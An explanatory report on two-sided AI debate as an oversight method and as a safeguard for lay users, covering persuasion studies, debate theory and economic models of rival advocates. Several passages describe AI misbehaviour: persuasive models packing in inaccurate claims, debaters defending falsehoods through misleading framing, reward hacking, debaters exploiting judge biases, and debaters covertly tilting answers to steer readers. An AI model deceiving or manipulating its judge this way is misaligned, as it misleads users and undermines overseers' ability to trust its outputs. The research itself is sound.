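# Two-sided AI debate as a safeguard for what non-expert users believe

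## What it means to hear two AI advocates instead of one assistant

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question, and a person, or sometimes another AI model, decides which answer is right. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Some people have since used it as a safeguard for members of the public who ask chatbots about health, politics or science and usually can't check the answers.

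Suppose someone wants to know whether homemade cloth masks block airborne viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. Normally they ask an assistant, get an answer with some reasons, and decide whether to believe it. If the answer is fluent but wrong, nothing in the conversation is likely to show them that it is wrong. In a debate, one AI system argues that the claim is true and cites research, while a second argues that it is false, cites its own research and disputes the first system's reading of the evidence. The person can question either system and decides what to believe after a few rounds.

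Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested almost exactly this setup. The mask claim is their example of a statement that people can misjudge even when their general view, that masks help, is sound. They collected 121 such claims about COVID-19, assigned two copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4o to opposite sides of each, and let lay people question them over three rounds. A session took about eleven minutes.

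An advocate, or debater, is an AI system that argues one side. The judge is whoever reads the debate and decides, which in this report is usually a person with no expertise in the subject. A debate has assigned sides when someone tells each advocate what to defend, regardless of which side the underlying model would otherwise support. A debate is user-facing when it is meant to help the reader form a belief rather than to produce training data for a model.

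Most experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that the experimenter has assigned to it. In most studies that answer is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. An ordinary assistant, by contrast, is meant to give the right answer, and on many questions it does so far more than half the time. So when an experiment finds that debate beats consultancy, it shows that two opposed advocates beat one advocate whose side was assigned more or less at random. It doesn't show whether they would also beat an ordinary assistant.

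### Why anyone wants a second advocate

People worried about persuasive AI before there was good evidence for it. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from around the end of 2021, pointed out that it is easier to train a model to persuade than to explain things correctly. A company can make a model more persuasive just by asking people whether it persuaded them, but to make its explanations more accurate, the company needs experts who can tell whether they are correct. The essay favoured truthful assistants and filters for manipulative content as remedies, and did not include debate among them.

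Two large studies in December 2025 then measured how persuasive conversational AI can be. In one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with people in the UK over 707 political issues. They first reported 76,977 participants, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives the number as more than 42,000. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. On a 100-point scale, their ratings moved by around 10 points more than those of people who had no such conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of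 GPT-4o's effect remained.

Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the average effect rose from 8.3 points to 10.6, a bigger gain than any other rhetorical strategy produced and several times the gain from tailoring arguments to the individual. Accuracy fell at the same time. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, against 78 per cent under other instructions. Training a reward model to pick the most persuasive reply also reduced accuracy, but by less. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by about 16 points and make some 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which nearly 30 per cent, or six or seven, would be inaccurate.

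This trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy does not always hold. Among models given identical chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Falsehoods also don't seem to be what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one model to use made-up information, its persuasive effect did not rise. David Rand of MIT, who worked on both December studies, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The errors look more like a by-product of packing in many claims.

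I think this detail matters a good deal for debate.

An opponent who refuted every inaccurate claim would still leave about fifteen accurate ones, all chosen because they support the same side. A second advocate would therefore need to catch errors and also supply the true facts that the other side left out.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that backed one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. About six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The effects were larger than those of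 most video advertisements, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Facts and evidence persuaded better than talk of a candidate's personality. In all three countries, the models backing right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to a Nature Asia press release (2025).

Every participant in these experiments faced one advocate at a time. Lin and colleagues built both pro-Trump and pro-Harris models, and each moved the other candidate's supporters toward its own side. Neither study tested what happens when a voter hears both, which is the question that user-facing debate raises. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, Argyle observes that democratic persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A second advocate adds another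 position, but not necessarily reliable information.

The laboratory results should also be discounted somewhat, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and researchers paid them to sit through it. Simon argues that outside an experiment, the hard part is getting people's attention. That limits the danger from a single persuasive chatbot, but it also limits how much debate can help, since following a debate takes more attention than reading an answer.

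### From a training method to something people read

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had a different problem in mind. Developers train models partly by having people reward good answers, which works only as long as people can recognise a good answer. For questions beyond the judges' ability, Irving and colleagues proposed a game:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
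3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can. Irving and colleagues hypothesize that honesty wins because a lie is harder to sustain than to refute. They note that, after training, the debate can stop once the agents have stated their answers. The user would then get an answer from a system that debate had trained to be honest, without needing to read any arguments. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (3 May 2018), came with a web version of the game that the public could try as an experiment with the method.

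The idea of the user as judge had appeared by March 2019. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described several ways to use agents after training. One could simply take the first answer, or have the agents play a thousand debates before a model of a human judge for a more dependable answer. But Irving said "the most interesting thing" was for the person with the question to act as judge and learn why an answer was right as well as what it was. This is user-facing debate, and an important feature is that the agents have already been trained in debate and remain free to agree. Irving was also wary of giving everyone such a system at once, because some people would misuse it.

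Later versions mostly drop that feature and use off-the-shelf models. The two "advisor systems" of Rahman and colleagues are copies of an ordinary commercial model. BlueDot's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* describes a hypothetical business owner who asks two models for rival growth strategies and has them debate which is better. *An AI vs AI debate tool to surface strong arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces a small public website where GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok argue randomly assigned sides. Its developer hopes to rank models by how often they change users' minds. That measure is a poor fit for a tool meant to improve thinking, because it would give a model just as much credit for changing a mind from right to wrong. In a student thesis, Nguyen had eight people discuss polarising topics with a pair of agents with opposed values, and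 they rated the discussion higher than one with a single agent.

The proposal that users should hear competing advocates exists as an aside in an interview, an experimental set-up, a teaching example and a few prototypes. None of these is a design for a product that millions would use. The arguments for the proposal come largely from the literature on training AI, and not all of them apply to debates meant for users.

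### What changes when a user reads the debate

In the 2018 paper's debate game, agents choose what to argue for, so "no one is forced to lie". If both believe the cloth-mask claim, both can say so and compete over who supports it better. Training doesn't reward fooling the judge in itself, and the hope is that both agents end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

When two debaters are assigned opposite sides of a question with one right answer and one wrong one, one of them has to defend the wrong answer, even if the underlying model would otherwise give the right one. Irving and colleagues set up their first tests this way, with one player fixed as honest and the other as a liar, because if the honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the winning strategy and training should find it. This setup makes sense for measuring whether honesty wins, but in a tool for the public,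 it means that the software argues for something false every time a user asks a factual question.

Current models need rules to keep them arguing their assigned sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side. Developers have trained these models to be truthful, so the two might otherwise have drifted toward the same position in different words. A debater can also defend a falsehood without inventing anything. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, staged debates about detective stories, with one advocate always accusing an innocent suspect. They forbade both sides to fabricate facts, but the wrong side could still make a case by giving true details a misleading interpretation.

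*Arguing for the truth*, a study of debate between language models, describes earlier work with "open" debate, in which debaters can choose which answer to argue for. This format falls between a single assistant and a debate with assigned sides. Neither advocate is assigned a false answer to defend, but if both choose the same answer, the user no longer hears two sides.

The judge's mistakes also have different consequences in training and in a user-facing debate. Training draws on many verdicts, so random errors can average out, but errors that all lean one way cannot, and advocates may learn to exploit them. Developers can select their judges, instruct them and take a majority vote. In a user-facing debate, the person who asked the question is the only judge, so if they come away with a false belief about masks, there are no other verdicts to offset the mistake.

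Debate can be used to train models or to inform users, and success in one setting is weak evidence about the other. Carro and colleagues report that recent work has trained models through debate with some success, including a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate reduced reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. These results support debate as a training method but don't show whether a person who reads a debate ends up better informed. Experiments with human judges are relevant to both questions, so the case for user-facing debate relies heavily on them, even though most were designed with training in mind.

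There are roughly four views on whether such debates would protect users. Some people think a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which gives an honest advocate a built-in advantage. Others expect advisers with opposed interests to reveal what the other would prefer to hide. Sceptics reply that competing for the judge's approval rewards persuasion more than truth, and that a second skilled persuader may only make the problem worse. A fourth group would rather work on a single accurate assistant, or on a critic that points out its mistakes, than have any system argue for the wrong answer.

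## The view that a lie is harder to defend than to refute

The case for debate starts from the idea that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every true fact the judge might check, while an honest opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, the judge can know far less than either advocate and still pick the honest one. In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

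They thought experiments were needed to find out whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question and judge, and did not assume that it holds everywhere.

### How a debate narrows to something the judge can check

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with two agents, Alice and Bob, who debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. The judge can't easily assess this answer, because it implies a comparison with every other place in the world. Bob answers Bali. The judge now has only two places to compare, and Bob is ahead because Bali is warmer. Alice replies, without defending Alaska's weather, that Bali is impossible because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The dispute has narrowed from the best destination in the world to the passport's delivery date. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which the judge can look up. If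 Alice has no further objection that she expects to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

The judge's choice depends on where the debate stops. A judge who stopped after Bob's first statement would have chosen Bali without knowing about the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. So the debate runs until one agent gives up, however sure the judge feels.

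The agents also have to stick to one line of argument. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, since Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. An agent needs to expose only one flaw to win, even if its opponent made several other points. Irving and colleagues admit that people may find this unintuitive. A judge who sees Alice refute Bob's weaker point may still believe his more moving one.

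A second example shows why a lie becomes harder to defend as a debate continues. Two people can see a photograph of a cat that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel of it. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that the animal is a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie to protect the last one, and each new lie is about a smaller part of the picture. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it to the judge.

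Staff at OpenAI played this game informally, and the honest player usually won. They usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie on the spot and the limit made the game fairer to the liar. That part of the honest player's advantage may not carry over to language models, which can produce plausible detail very quickly. The honest player could still rely on the pixel, because a fluent liar cannot change its colour.

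### Why two opponents can prove more than one answer

Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power, such as the square, of the length of the question q.

Suppose a single assistant answers a question q and gives some evidence x, which the judge H checks. The judge can then settle the questions in the class NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. A completed sudoku, for example, proves that the puzzle has a solution. In symbols, the answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that H accepts some x. But many claims have no obvious short proof. "Alaska is the best destination" is a claim about all the alternatives, and no single piece of evidence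 for Alaska rules them out.

With a second advocate, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means Alice has an argument x that the judge H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. Each extra statement adds another "there is" or "for every". Suppose Alice argues that someone can fly to Bali next month and Bob argues that they can't. Alice speaks, Bob replies, Alice may answer, and the judge decides.

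| Alice opens with | Bob replies | Alice's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A direct flight | The passport has expired | Renewal takes two weeks |
| A direct flight | The flight is full | None |
| A flight with one stop | The passport has expired | Renewal takes two weeks |
| A flight with one stop | The flight is full | The booking page shows free seats |

Working backwards from the last column shows who wins. If Alice opens with the direct flight, Bob replies that it is full, and she loses. If she opens with the one-stop flight, she has an answer to both of Bob's replies. So she has a winning opening, and the correct verdict is yes. The judge hears only three of the nine statements in the table, but the others still matter because Bob would have used a better reply if he had one.

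Now suppose the one-stop flight is full too. The correct verdict becomes no, and Bob can win by pointing out that the flight is full. But if Bob thinks only of the passport, Alice wins with a false claim, and the judge sees nothing wrong. A short exchange can stand in for the whole table only if both sides choose their best moves.

If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, optimal debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who should win by going through the tree of possible debates one branch at a time and reusing the same memory for each branch. That could take exponentially long, but the computer needs only enough memory for one branch.

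Debate gets that far because it can narrow a dispute over a very long computation to a single step. Alice states the result and what the computer's memory held halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains an error. Bob picks a half, Alice states what the memory held in the middle of it, and they repeat this until only one step remains.

Irving and colleagues apply the same trick to counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to split her count between two halves, and says there are four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half. Alice then says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks the second group. She says there is one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to name a prime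 in it. She says 15, which the judge finds is divisible by 3. At every split, Alice's two numbers have to add up to the number she gave before, so if that number is false, at least one of the two must be false as well. For numbers up to about a billion, thirty splits are enough, and the judge only has to check the sums and test one number.

Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a second advocate greatly expands what a limited judge can verify. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

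### The digit experiment of 2018

Language models were too weak in 2018 for a serious debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random inked pixels. Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

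| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, liar free to change digit | With debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The last column is a demanding test because the honest player had to beat all nine possible wrong digits to get credit for an image. Making the liar commit in advance accounted for about half of the gain with six pixels and more than two-thirds with four. That fits the theory, in which a liar who can't change its answer has fewer ways to avoid being refuted.

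The experiment is weak evidence about chatbots. Neither player could fake a pixel, whereas a chatbot can misquote a study. The players were search programs that tested 10,000 continuations on the judge itself before each move, which is impossible with a human reader. The rules about evidence also influenced which lies worked. Successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels. An honest player couldn't point to the blank space that would have ruled out an 8.

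### Honest advocates with limited computing power

The 2018 theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. The first assumption hides the serious problem of obfuscated arguments. An honest debater with limited computing power might be sure that such an argument is wrong but need an impossibly long time to find the error.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest advocate needs little more computing time than it would take to solve the problem directly. For a problem that takes T steps, the honest advocate's time is proportional to T log T. The dishonest advocate loses more often than not, even with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge answers doesn't grow with T.

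In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The advocates can also question separate copies of each other, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination. The copies can't coordinate, so it is harder for them to keep a false story consistent.

A second version allows for noise in human judgement. In the paper's example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, excluding any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out a particular study and estimates a three-in-four chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at that study but not the rest of the review. Alice wins if the share of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

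This works only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to the judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, K. If K is 2, shifting the probability of every judgement by one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by less than two percentage points. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of K. The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

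A fixed number of judgements can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, settling one disputed step would take roughly 20 million samples of human judgement. Proofs often use looser constants than necessary, and the version Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer has different ones. Still, the theorem gives no reason to think a few raters would be enough, let alone one user.

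The result also covers noise but not bias. If half of all raters misread a study at random, polling more of them gives a stable estimate that Alice can predict. If nearly everyone misreads it in the same way, the misreading counts as the truth in the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions, though they note in slides about the work that debaters may exploit such questions.

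The same slides give an example of a judge settling a dispute without understanding the method in question. One system claims that it can break the one-way function behind Bitcoin by "centriphylation", an invented word. Its opponent replies that the method will fail on at least one of a set of attached inputs or won't finish within an hour. The first system supplies its code, the judge runs it, and the code doesn't work. Many questions that people ask chatbots have no comparable test, though some depend on whether a cited study contains a particular number.

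Theorists have another reason for wanting two advocates. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that, for purely mathematical problems, a judge can verify any PSPACE claim by questioning a single untrusted system. But the method needs an exact description of the computation the judge is checking, and no one can write out the program behind a person's judgement that a study is flawed; one can only ask the person. When a computation relies on judgements like that, the single-system theorem fails, but debate between two systems still works.

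### How many human judgements a debate needs

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits, or single yes-or-no entries, that a judge has to read. Alice again writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one step. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the disputed entry and the two entries it depends on. A pointer into a list of a million steps takes about 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no choices can single out any item. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits.

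They prove that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge reads needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million bits, they put the figure at about 20 bits. It is a little higher when the computation is much longer than the input; by the same formula, a trillion steps would take about 43 bits.

The judge does most of that reading only to find where to look. The judge then rules on one step and has to get it right. The proof also again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list realistic debaters and tests with actual language models as open problems.

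In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues studied debaters with limited computing power and found that the computation needed depends on how fragile the argument is. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the relevant papers support it, and Alice says that 66 out of 99 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Her opponent, Bob, can check some of the 66 at random without knowing which ones those are. Checking one gives him about a one-in-four chance of catching her, and if he checks ten, he misses only about one time in twenty.

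If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this fragile. Their reason is that people should distrust any argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong.

Most arguments have several layers. Whether a paper supports a claim may depend on its methods, and the soundness of those methods may depend on further details. Li and colleagues summarise the fragility of each layer in a number, ρ, which is 4 in the example with 66 papers. With d layers, one run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1 in 64 for three layers. Checking everything would involve 99 × 99 × 99 items, or almost a million, so a few hundred runs take far less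 work. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking for it.

The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed to get around obfuscated arguments (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). Prover-estimator debate guarantees honest answers on average across many questions, and the newer protocol extends the guarantee to each individual question. That would be valuable to someone with one question about a medicine, but the guarantee depends on repeating the debate. To reach 99 per cent in the three-layer example, someone would have to run the debate about 300 times, and a user reads it only once. Bob can do better than a random pick if he knows where the error is, but then the user is relying on Bob's skill rather than the theorem.

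*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a judge can verify a claim by questioning a single system if the conclusion would survive a small fraction of wrong judgements. Li and colleagues describe this condition as a special case of their own condition. On this evidence, at least for robust arguments, the theoretical need for a second advocate is smaller than it looked in 2018.

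### What the theorems assume, and what a user-facing debate lacks

Chen and colleagues doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic: the two systems need proper incentives and equal abilities, and one of them has to be truthful. Together with the conditions in the 2018 paper, this gives four assumptions to compare with a debate that ordinary users read:

- Both advocates play optimally, or close to it.
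- They are equally strong.
- The judge reliably decides the single step on which the debate ends.
- The contest is zero-sum, so neither advocate gains by letting the other's lie pass.

Equal strength is the easiest condition to arrange. Two copies of one model are evenly matched if they have the same tools and computing budget, as was roughly true of the two GPT-4o advocates in the cloth-mask study. Even then, the order of speaking can matter. In the digit game with six pixels and a committed liar, the honest player won 90.4 per cent of the time when the liar went first and 87.4 per cent when the honest player went first. Irving and colleagues suggest running the debate in both orders, which would double what the user has to read.

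Optimal play is much further off. In the 2018 proposal, agents improve by debating each other many times, but Irving and colleagues could not guarantee that this would produce optimal play. Most user-facing debates use models that haven't had this training. An ordinary model may well have learned the fact that would refute its opponent's case and still fail to bring it up, like the Bob who thought only of the passport.

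The contest is zero-sum in form only. One side wins when the user picks an answer, but an untrained advocate has never been rewarded or penalized for a verdict. Irving and colleagues wanted a strictly zero-sum contest because rewarding both agents for seeming honest could lead them to agree on the same lie.

The assumption about the judge is the hardest to meet. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited only by the ability of the AI systems, and that nobody knows whether people are above it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also stresses the need for experiments with people to find out. One worry Irving and colleagues list is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge has always believed, Bob may never dislodge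 it. The theory also needs a judge who keeps listening until one side gives up and then decides on the last disputed step. Users don't have to follow these rules, and someone who chats with two advocates for ten minutes is more likely to go by an overall impression.

The theorems can still hold when debaters are assigned sides. In the mathematical versions, Alice always argues for yes and Bob for no, and the one with the correct answer wins under optimal play. But assigning sides removes the hope that both agents will tell the truth because they are free to agree. The theorems also put no limit on how many false statements the loser makes. This hardly matters for training, since only the verdict feeds back into the model, but a user also reads the false statements and may remember them.

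Requiring one advocate to argue yes and the other no also means that neither will tell the user when the evidence is too thin to settle the question. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and shows why that ignorance is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could have argued that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and Bob would then have had to find an advantage of Bali that settles the matter.

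In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol, people decide disputed steps during training, and the user is not meant to be the judge. Once the system is in use, the debate runs without human judgement, and the user can trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection. A product could work this way, with a second model checking in the background and the user reading just one answer. The theorems support this design better than one that asks a member of the public to choose between two advocates.

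Even a perfect debate would leave part of the user's understanding unprotected. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue point out that an advocate can usually win in many ways, depending on which true points it makes, how it frames them and in what order. In their model, which uses the noisy-judge protocol of 2023, a debater could tilt each of its estimates slightly without hurting its chances of winning, and the tilts revealed information about a second, unrelated question. The total amount of information could grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for debaters that keep tilting the same way, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a debate about cloth masks, the advocate with the correct answer could win with accurate claims chosen to make the reader trust one political party more than another.

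## The view that rival advisers reveal what each would hide

An advocate can mislead people just by leaving out the facts that hurt its case. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and one of their remedies is to add a second adviser who wants the opposite outcome, so that each adviser would like to show whatever the other would like to hide. The argument relies only on these opposed interests, and doesn't assume that either adviser is honest or that lies are hard to defend.

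*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advisers who can withhold evidence but not fake it. Suppose a garage inspects a used car that would normally sell for £6,000. It finds new brakes, which add £500 to the value, and a worn gearbox, which takes off £1,500. The seller and a rival dealer who wants the buyer's business both have the report. Neither can alter it, but each can choose which pages to show the buyer.

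| Who shows pages | What the buyer sees | What a trusting buyer thinks the car is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Seller only | New brakes | £6,500 |
| Rival only | Worn gearbox | £4,500 |
| Both | Brakes and gearbox | £5,000, the true value |

The seller hides the pages that lower the buyer's estimate, and the rival gains by showing those same pages. This works even if the buyer knows nothing about cars and isn't suspicious.

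A suspicious buyer might work out what the seller is hiding without the rival's help. If the report scores the car from 1 to 10, a seller with a 10 will show it. A buyer who sees no score can then infer that it is 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 shows it too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if the buyer knows that the seller has a score and could easily show it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine usually doesn't know which studies exist, so they can't infer anything when the chatbot leaves one out. A rival advocate that has found the same studies can mention the missing one.

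### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

The two dealers already had the report, but often someone has to find the evidence first. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why a neutral investigator may not look hard enough. Suppose a company is deciding whether to raise a price, lower it or leave it alone, and rewards the investigator only for findings that change the price. An investigator who finds good evidence for raising it has no reason to look for evidence for lowering it. Evidence for both would cancel out, the company would leave the price alone, and the investigator would get no reward. If the company instead hires one advocate to argue for raising the price and another to argue for lowering it, and rewards each when the price moves in that direction, both have a reason to search.

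Language models don't work for pay, so the argument applies to them only if instructions or training play the same role. Assigning sides does this to some extent, because it directs each advocate to look for one kind of evidence. But a developer could also instruct a single assistant to look for both kinds.

### When more persuaders mean more information

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) let the persuaders decide what evidence to gather as well as what to show. Their main results hold because a persuader can add to what the others reveal but can't take any of it away.

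In one of their examples, 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent. A prosecutor working alone designs an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone. A defence lawyer working alone gathers no evidence, so the judge acquits everyone and again gets 70 right. When both take part, the defence gains by proving that the 30 wrongly flagged defendants are innocent, and the prosecutor can't hide that proof. In the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing course), the evidence shows who is guilty and the judge gets all 100 verdicts right.

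In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) worked out how much a user can gain from a misaligned AI with no rival. The user answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and the AI knows the answers but wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. They proved that its advice can close at most half the gap between the user's unaided score and a perfect one, so someone who would get six out of ten alone could get at most eight. If the answers are unrelated to one another, the advice doesn't help. In the most favourable example they give, the user's score rises from 3.1 out of six to 3.9.

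Competition does better than this when interests are opposed, and another example from Gentzkow and Kamenica shows how much that condition matters. Two firms advertise to a consumer who can buy from either or from neither. Either both products are bad, both are good, or only the second firm's is good. The consumer always learns whether the second firm alone has a good product, because the firms disagree about whether they want that known. But the consumer may never learn whether both products are good or both are bad, because both firms want the consumer to be optimistic. Similarly, two advocates arguing over which of two treatments is better have no reason to mention that neither works.

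More persuaders can even leave the user worse off. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two persuaders who each want the user to know an important fact, but not both that fact and a trivial one. If both are already revealing the trivial fact, neither can hide it by going silent alone, and neither wants to add the important one. A single persuader would have revealed only the important fact.

### Competing AI providers that each lean a different way

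*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to AI companies. Each provider first fixes how its model will respond in any conversation, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. The user learns how the models behave, talks to them and then acts. The providers care about what the user does, but none has to want exactly what the user wants.

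Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. Suppose drug X would give a patient 7 points of benefit and drug Y would give 5. Each drug's maker runs a medical AI that scores a drug by its benefit to the patient, plus 4 points if it is the maker's own product.

| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 7 | 5 |
| Value to X's maker | 11 | 5 |
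| Value to Y's maker | 7 | 9 |
| Average of the two makers | 9 | 7 |

The average is always the patient's benefit plus 2, so the biases cancel. In general, the condition is

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*. Here Uᵢ is what provider *i* gets from the action, u is what the user gets, the weights w are not negative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error. In the drug example, both weights are one half, c is −2 and ε is zero.

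They prove that, in every equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI. This version of the theorem assumes that an aligned AI could have taught the user which action was best.

A courtroom example from the same paper shows why the theorem holds. This time two defendants in three are guilty. The prosecutor's AI gets 2 points when the judge convicts a guilty defendant and 1 when she convicts an innocent one. The defence's AI gets 2 points when she acquits an innocent defendant and 1 when she acquits a guilty one. The judge's score is the sum of theirs, which means 2 points for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Over three typical cases, the scores are:

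| What the judge learns | Prosecution | Defence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she convicts all three | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The defence vouches for the innocent defendant and one guilty one, and she acquits both | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Everything | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The middle row shows what happens if each AI ignores the other. The prosecution stays silent because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence says just enough to win acquittals. The judge does no better than if she had heard nothing. But the prosecution could raise its score from 2 to 4 by telling her everything. The two AIs' scores always add up to the judge's, so whenever she has fewer than 6 points, at least one AI has less than it would get in the bottom row. That AI can raise its score to the bottom-row amount by disclosing everything, so no outcome that gives the judge fewer than 6 points is stable.

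The middle row also means that consulting two biased chatbots is not enough if each company designed its own without regard to the other, because the benefit comes from the companies reacting to each other.

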